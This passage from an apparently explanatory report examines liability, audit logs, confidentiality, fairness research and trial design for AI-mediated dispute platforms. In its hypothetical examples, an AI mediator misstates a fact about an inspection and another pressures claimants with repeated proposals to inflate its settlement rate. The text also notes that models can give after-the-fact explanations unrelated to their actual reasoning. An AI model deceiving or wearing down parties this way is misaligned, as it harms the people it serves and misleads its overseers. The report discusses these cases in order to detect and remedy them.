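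The overseer's legal position depends on what they saw. If an alert marked the sentence as unsupported and the overseer released it unread, that looks careless, and an employer normally answers for an employee's carelessness. An independent mediator could be personally liable, although their contract may limit this and some US mediators who work for courts have immunity. If the sentence was one of thousands in an unflagged case, blaming the overseer would obscure the platform's responsibility for giving one person 400 cases, which is the shift of blame that Green warned about.

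The homeowner did nothing wrong and may keep the benefit. That changes if the sentence also appeared in a shared draft. The homeowner would know that no inspector had come, and accepting the contractor's $9,500 offer without correcting the error would give the contractor a much better argument for undoing the deal. It also changes if the party who benefits owns the platform, because the AI mediator's statement may then count as that party's own.

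The contractor could end up worse off even if he wins that argument. He would have to return the $9,500 and start again with a claim worth, on average, $12,000 after costs. If undoing the settlement costs $3,000, he would lose an expected $500.

The platform should compensate the harmed party first and then recover what it can from the developer or the mediation provider, because it controls the safeguards, holds the evidence and can spread the cost. If one case in 200 produced a $4,000 loss, compensating everyone would add $20 to the price of each case. Claims can be limited to false statements that appear in the log and have no source in the file, which should address any concern from platforms that disappointed parties will invent errors.

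A settlement could also include a 14-day correction period, during which either party could ask to reopen the deal if the software had misstated an important fact. Until it ends, the homeowner can't be sure the dispute is over, so the period makes more sense for a $13,500 settlement than for a $40 refund.

### The log an investigator would need

The contractor's claim depends on showing exactly what the software wrote and why nobody stopped it.

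| Record | What it shows in the damp case |
|---|---|
| Each message as the party saw it, with the time | Whether the contractor read the false sentence before accepting |
| The documents and messages available to the software | Whether anything in the file mentioned an inspection |
| Model version, prompt and settings | Whether other cases ran on the same faulty setup |
| Draft messages, automatic checks, alerts and their thresholds | Whether a check caught the sentence and what happened next |
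| What the overseer opened, when, for how long and what they changed | Whether the overseer had a fair chance to notice |
| Changes to rules and prompts, with the name of whoever approved them | Whether somebody had recently turned off the fact check |
| Offers, votes and the final text | Whether the contractor's position fell after the false sentence |

If asked afterwards why it mentioned an inspector, the model may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original error. Running the case again is more useful, but language models can answer the same prompt differently, so the sentence's absence from the new answer does not prove that it was absent from the original.

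The platform could alter its own log, so it should store a digital fingerprint of the log with an outside body whenever a case closes. Any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the logs must generally be kept for at least six months. That is too short for deciding who is responsible for a bad settlement, since in England, for example, a party usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. But storing two people's private messages for that long risks a leak, so the platform should encrypt them, restrict access and delete them once the time for claims has passed.

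### Opening the log without ending confidentiality

The confidentiality that lets people speak openly in mediation can also hide a mediator's mistake, and legal systems disagree about which concern comes first.

California protects the confidentiality of mediation especially strictly. In *Cassel v Superior Court* (2011), its supreme court barred a man who was suing his lawyers for malpractice from using his private conversations with them about a mediation as evidence. An English court was more flexible in *Farm Assist v DEFRA* (2009), where one side alleged that it had settled under economic duress. The judge refused to excuse the mediator from giving evidence, despite a confidentiality clause. The EU's 2008 mediation directive protects mediators from having to testify in cross-border cases, with narrow exceptions that do not include ordinary misrepresentation.

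The Uniform Mediation Act, in force in about a dozen US states, lets a judge privately examine evidence that a party needs to challenge a settlement, and admit it if the need substantially outweighs the interest in confidentiality. The judge still cannot force the mediator to testify on that question. But the Act defines a mediator as an individual, so a court might decide that a conversation with software was not mediation. The contractor could then use the log freely, and so could anyone suing either party about something else.

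A platform can avoid much of this uncertainty by having both sides agree to written terms before the talks. The terms would make their messages confidential but allow an investigator to open the log to examine a specific allegation of error, threats or misconduct. Local law may limit such an agreement, so a platform needs legal advice in each place where it operates.

Splitting the log in two reduces how much anyone has to read. Auditors could routinely examine the first part, which would hold times, software versions, alerts and the overseer's actions, but not the parties' words. The second part would hold the messages and stated limits under seal, with one key held by the platform and another by an independent body.

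In the damp case, the investigator would first read the sentence in the contractor's own chat. They would then search the rest of the file, including the homeowner's private session, for any mention of an inspection. The report to the contractor needs to say only that the file contained no record of an inspection. It would not mention that the homeowner had been willing to pay $15,000.

This does not solve every case, because explaining to the homeowner why a $14,900 settlement was lopsided would still reveal the contractor's limit, as it would during the talks. The platform could pay compensation without showing how it calculated the amount, but the homeowner would then have to trust the investigator.

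### Where to take a complaint

A complaint should go first to someone at the platform who did not supervise the case. That person should have a deadline for answering and the power to freeze a payment. The next step should be an outside reviewer whom the platform pays but cannot dismiss for finding against it. For a claim the size of the contractor's, these two steps will often be the only affordable ones.

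Public authorities can deal with repeated faults, though they seldom recover an individual's money. Under the new EU consumer directive, national authorities must check listed dispute bodies where necessary, for example after well-founded complaints of systematic breaches. Dispute bodies and consumer authorities must also exchange information about business practices that attract repeated complaints. This exchange could expose the building firm with 200 private settlements and one unlawful charge, although the dispute body has no power to rule the practice unfair.

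Complaints about personal data go to the data protection authority, and complaints about the AI system usually go to a national regulator. However, the European Union's 2026 amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. A platform that uses another company's model would normally remain under the national regulator. Any fines the AI Office collects go into the EU budget, so the contractor would still need to go to the platform or a court to recover the $2,500.

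## Testing whether the process is fair and accepted

Complaints reveal only some bad settlements, because many people never find out that theirs was bad. A platform owner therefore has to look for unfairness, and it helps to separate two meanings of legitimacy. A process is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept it and do what they agreed to do, and in the normative sense only if it deserves that acceptance.

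Suppose 100 tenants use a platform to recover deposits of $1,000 each. Each has a 95% chance of winning in court and would spend $150 on the case, so each claim is worth $800. A warm, patient AI mediator persuades them all to accept $400. They rate it highly, the landlords pay within a week and nobody complains. People clearly accept this process, but it doesn't deserve their acceptance, because the tenants unknowingly gave up half of what their claims were worth. (A tenant who knew the claim was worth $800 and took $400 to be done with it by Friday would have less to object to.)

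People can also reject a process that deserves acceptance. A platform could have accurate software and independent overseers and still attract no cases because people don't want a machine involved in their dispute. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, reports that lawyers were excited about the American Arbitration Association's tool but that many were reluctant to go first. Neither reaction shows whether the tool is fair.

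*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites two legal theorists who tried to define a standard of fair process for courts. Lon Fuller thought that adjudication depends on each party's chance to present evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron argued that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having a view of their own to present. In mediation, where nobody imposes a decision, much more depends on consent. The parties need true information, a realistic idea of their alternatives and the freedom to refuse.

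### What people look for in a procedure

Thibaut and Walker explained people's preferences among procedures mainly by who controls the evidence and the decision. Later psychologists, notably Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, found that people also care about how they are treated during a procedure. These psychologists usually describe four elements of that treatment. Voice is a chance to give one's own account. Neutrality means applying the same rules to both sides. Respect includes courtesy and taking someone's concerns seriously. Trust is the belief that whoever runs the process is sincerely trying to be fair.

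Having a say can matter to people even when it has little influence on the outcome, because being asked to speak shows them that they count. But they must also feel heard. One study cited by Chen and colleagues found that speaking up made a procedure seem less fair when people had little chance of influencing the result. Adding an "anything else?" box to a platform could therefore make the process seem less fair if the answers have no effect.

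Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, makes a related argument in its *MAICON 2025 Highlights*. She says the AI Arbitrator's summaries can strengthen procedural fairness and make parties more likely to accept the outcome by reflecting their claims back to them. That fits the research on voice. But the summaries would increase acceptance, at least for a while, even if the arbitrator never read the parties' corrections.

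Explanations matter too, especially to people who lose, who accept them more readily if they are specific and seem sincere. All this research describes what people experience as fair, and a platform can use it to treat people better or to make poor terms easier to accept.

### How people judge a machine

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on whether people would see an AI judge as unfair. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one version of a story about John Smith, who loses in every version. In one, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, and the seller's terms require arbitration. The others concern bail and a prison sentence. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether he could trace how each factor affected the decision. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

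Replacing the human with an algorithm lowered the average fairness rating by 0.47 on a seven-point scale. A hearing raised it by 0.30, and a traceable decision raised it by 0.31. A second experiment, in March 2021, tested only the bail story, with 5,086 people. In that experiment, the algorithm lowered the rating by 0.58, while a hearing raised it by 0.29 and traceability by 0.30. A hearing raised the algorithm's rating about as much as the human's, although when the algorithm decided, John spoke only to a computer that transcribed his words.

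People would see an algorithm that offered both improvements as about as fair as a human who offered neither. They would still see a human who offered both as fairer. The relevant comparison depends on the dispute. For a $300 claim, the realistic human alternative may be a quick decision based only on written documents, with two lines of explanation.

The refund story is the closest to the disputes a platform handles, and people rated its procedure as the least fair. Even with a human arbitrator, the average rating was 3.59, compared with 4.63 for bail and 4.97 for sentencing. The seller's compulsory arbitration clause may have lowered the ratings, but the experiment did not test this. In this story, a hearing raised the rating by 0.46, more than the 0.35 by which the algorithm lowered it.

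Chen and colleagues also estimated why people thought less of the algorithm. Doubts about its accuracy explained 29% of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness 27%, the feeling that it did not understand John 12%, and his lack of voice only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not verify. If they are roughly right, evidence that the software works well would increase acceptance more than making it sound human.

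Those participants judged a stranger's case at a time when most people had not used a chatbot, and John could not refuse the result. In the story, "traceable" meant that a flowchart let anyone see how changing a fact would change the decision. A language model's fluent reasons may not reflect how it reached a figure, so the experiments are not evidence that such reasons make a process fairer.

People respond to explanations, though. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with AI assistance. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. Explanations raised confidence in the process from 2.82 to 4.22 out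 of seven. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

In the Dublin study, feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This does not contradict the earlier American finding about accuracy, which concerned why people prefer human judges, not why explanations increase trust.

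Fewer appeals are a good sign only if the decisions are right. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) argue for a right to explanations of AI used in courts because it is valuable to be able to contest a decision. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it helps the losing party find a mistake and appeal. A platform could test its explanations by giving volunteers invented cases in which the proposed price is based on a false inspection report. If fewer volunteers catch the error with an explanation than without one, the explanation is making them less careful.

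### Whether adding a human helps

Neither study shows whether people accept AI more readily when a human oversees it. Chen and colleagues compared a human with an algorithm but did not test the two together, and everyone in the Dublin study read about AI assistance. Dyspute.ai's early testers asked for a human somewhere in the process, which suggests demand for one.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites earlier research that, according to its title, found that human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate. If the same holds for mediation, adding an overseer could make a platform more popular but its settlements worse, and an owner who measured only popularity would mistake that for success.

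The word "overseer" may also reassure people before the overseer has done anything. To measure this, the platform can tell the parties who will handle their case and immediately ask how fair they expect the process to be. It should ask again after the talks. If parties who were told they have an overseer expect more fairness than those who weren't, and the gap exists before the first message, it comes from the label.

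### Surveys of professionals

In September 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and Jus Mundi, a legal research company, published a survey of arbitration professionals. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (American Arbitration Association, 2026) reports that those who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. Both sponsors have a commercial interest in that finding. The AAA sells the AI Arbitrator, and Jus Mundi uses its own AI technology to provide legal research and tools for choosing arbitrators, according to its blog, Daily Jus (2025).

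The title describes trust growing, but the finding compares users with non-users. These groups can differ in trust even if nobody's trust changes. Suppose 50 of 100 arbitrators trust AI. If 40 of them start using it, but only ten of the others do, then 80% of users trust AI, compared with 20% of non-users.

Some evidence suggests that distrust can keep people from using AI in the first place. An earlier survey reported in Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* found that only 13% of arbitrators used AI tools, and some of those who objected to AI cited ethics and trust. People who have a bad experience with AI may also stop using it, leaving satisfied people as the regular users. Or a third factor could explain both trust and use, such as an employer that pays for good tools and trains people to use them.

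To test whether using an AI tool makes arbitrators trust it more, the AAA could offer the tool and training to a randomly chosen half of a group of arbitrators, then survey the whole group six months later, including those who never opened the tool. An increase in trust would not show that the trust was justified.

A bigger survey can still be unrepresentative. A 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case drew 2,402 responses, along with 117 interviews. Respondents included arbitrators, academics, companies' own lawyers and people who fund arbitration claims. Their views are useful to an arbitration institution but a poor guide to what a homeowner with one dispute thinks of an AI mediator.

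### What to measure

A platform can learn more from its own cases. Seven measures cover most of what an owner needs, though each can mislead.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement rate | Settlements as a share of all cases filed | Looks better if the owner leaves out cases that one side never joined |
| Distance from a benchmark | Settlement minus an independent estimate of the claim's value, as a share of the claim | Overpayments and underpayments can cancel out |
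| Compliance after six months | Share of settlements in which both sides did everything they promised | People readily comply with terms that favour them |
| Reopened cases | Share of settled disputes that return to the platform or go to court within a year | A party may be too tired or poor to try again |
| Differences between groups, and between repeat and one-time users | Compare the other measures for each group | One group may simply bring stronger claims |
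| Override rate | Share of reviewed proposals that the overseer changes or blocks | A low rate can mean good software or an inattentive overseer |
| Complaints | Complaints per 100 cases, and the share upheld | People can't complain about harm they don't notice |

The benchmark takes the most work. For a random sample of cases, two experienced lawyers who have not seen the settlement read the file and estimate what a court would do. Suppose they give the contractor a 65% chance of winning the $20,000, which makes the expected award $13,000. Subtracting the contractor's $2,000 in costs gives the low end of a reasonable range, $11,000, and adding the homeowner's $3,000 in costs gives the high end, $16,000. The $14,900 settlement is within that range but above its $13,500 midpoint by $1,400, which is 7% of the claim.

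One such case isn't enough to show a tilt towards the firm. Suppose settlements typically vary around the midpoint by 20% of the claim. The average of ten cases then has a standard error of about 6%, so a 7% tilt could easily be chance. With 200 cases the standard error is 1.4%, and the same tilt is strong evidence that something favours the firm. The benchmark also helps with the problem of stronger claims, because it compares each settlement with the value of that case.

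Differences between social groups need the same treatment. In *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?*, Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy (2020) explore whether online court proceedings could eliminate differences in outcomes that correlate with litigants' visible identity. Hiding people's faces may well help, but an AI mediator can still pick up clues to their identity from names, spelling and phrasing. A platform often won't know its users' ethnicity or whether they have a disability, so outside researchers could ask users to volunteer this information and keep it from the mediator and its overseers.

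### How a high settlement rate can hide pressure

Suppose two AI mediators each handle 100 similar claims worth $5,000 to the claimant after costs. The first settles 60 of them at about $5,000. The second settles the same 60 at that amount, but it keeps sending new proposals and reminders of trial costs until 20 more claimants give in and settle for $3,000. Its settlement rate is 80%, compared with 60% for the first, so a manager comparing the two would probably choose it.

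The other averages would barely show the problem. Those 20 people lost $40,000 in total, but the average loss across the 80 settlements is only $500. Compliance would probably be very high, since the firms are paying less than they should. Few of the claimants would reopen a case they were desperate to finish.

The owner needs to look at late settlements separately. If people who accept after three refusals get $3,000 and people who accept the first proposal get $5,000, the repeated proposals seem to be wearing people down. Whoever makes the follow-up call should ask people whether they felt able to refuse and what they thought would happen if they did. Asking only about satisfaction is less useful, because someone may report being satisfied out of relief that a bad experience is over.

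Incentives can create the same pressure. Hale and Gratch paid their novice mediators a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 when the parties agreed, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the deal achieved, and no bonus when a party walked away. They also scored a walk-away as zero for both sides. That is reasonable in a game, but a tenant who rejects $400 and wins $1,000 in court was right to walk away. A platform that chose its software by settlement rate would count that tenant's refusal as a failure.

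### A trial with three groups

A platform could test what the AI mediator and the overseer each contribute by randomly assigning disputes to an AI mediator with an overseer, an AI mediator alone, or a trained human mediator. A trained person would first screen every case for threats and incapacity. Both parties would then agree to accept any of the three before learning which they had been assigned. The platform has to assign whole disputes rather than each party separately, since the two sides share a mediator.

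The group without an overseer still needs some protection. A small safety team could watch all three groups for threats and ignore everything else. The trial would then measure what an overseer adds beyond that team, which is less than the full value of oversight. An outside committee should be able to stop the trial early in any group if people are being harmed.

The number of cases depends on the size of the effect. Suppose one group settles 50% of its disputes and the platform wants to detect a rise to 60% in another. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial would wrongly report a difference one time in 20 if none existed. With 80% power, it would detect the rise four times in five. The number needed in each group is

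(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

so three groups need about 1,155 disputes. If half of a platform's 400 monthly cases joined, recruitment would take about six months. Comparing every pair of groups gives three chances of a false alarm, and a standard correction raises the total to about 1,540.

Hale and Gratch had only 50 to 59 disputes in each group. A trial that size would detect a rise in the settlement rate from 50% to 60% only about one time in six. Their AI mediator's settlement rate was about 11 points higher than the novices', but the data are compatible with anything from 8 points lower to 30 points higher. The experiment therefore does not show whether the AI mediator affects settlement.

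Repeat users increase the required sample size again, because cases from the same firm tend to have similar outcomes. If each firm brings ten cases and outcomes within a firm have a correlation of 0.05, the required sample size rises by 45%, from 385 to about 560 per group. The platform can limit this increase by capping the number of cases from each firm.

A better main outcome than the settlement rate is the share of all assigned disputes that end in a settlement that is within the benchmark range and that both sides have kept after six months. A good overseer may lower the settlement rate by blocking bad deals. In a hypothetical trial, the AI mediator alone settles 240 of 385 disputes (62%), but 40 of the settlements fall outside the benchmark range and another 20 are broken within six months, leaving 180 (47%). With an overseer, it settles 220 of another 385, of which ten fall outside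 the range and ten more are broken, leaving 200 (52%). The overseer looks harmful if only the settlement rate is measured, although more disputes end in settlements that meet both conditions. Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take roughly 1,600 disputes per group, so a single platform might have to run the trial with others.

The analysis must count every dispute in the group it was assigned to. Suppose 60 of the 385 disputes in an AI group end because someone quits on learning that the mediator is software, and 195 of the remaining 325 settle. The settlement rate is 60% among the disputes that continued but 51% among all those assigned. Leaving out the disputes where someone quit would hide one of the effects the trial is supposed to measure.

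A trial like this is harder to run than to design. Two earlier attempts at randomised trials of court ODR broke down, so a month's rehearsal is worthwhile to check that staff follow the assignments and that enough people answer the follow-up questions. The platform should also publish its choice of main outcome measure before the trial starts, so that it can't pick the most flattering one afterwards. The model, prompts and alert thresholds should not change until the last case closes, except for urgent safety fixes.

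### Harms the trial would miss

Rare harms are the most obvious gap. If a mediator's mistakes expose one person in 1,000 to violence, a group of 385 disputes has a 68% chance of containing no such case. Even if the group contains none, the true rate could still be about one in 130. Incident reports and planted test cases are better than comparing averages for finding these failures.

The trial also leaves out people who never take part. Screening removes people who are frightened or incapable, and the consent rule removes anyone who refuses to deal with software. If the platform later became compulsory, it would add the people the trial had excluded. A defendant who missed the notice and lost by default would not appear in the results either.

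Some harms would be the same in all three groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal them. If a contract sends every failed mediation to expensive arbitration, homeowners bargain from a weaker position whoever mediates. An unlawful charge in a firm's standard contract could remain in place through 1,155 private settlements without affecting any difference between the groups. The benchmark would not reveal the charge either if the lawyers did not notice it.

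Other harms take longer than six months to develop. A building firm might need a year to learn which phrases change the price the AI mediator proposes, and could then use them in every case. A private message could leak three years later, after both parties had reported that they were satisfied. Once the platform replaces the model, the trial's results describe software no longer in use.
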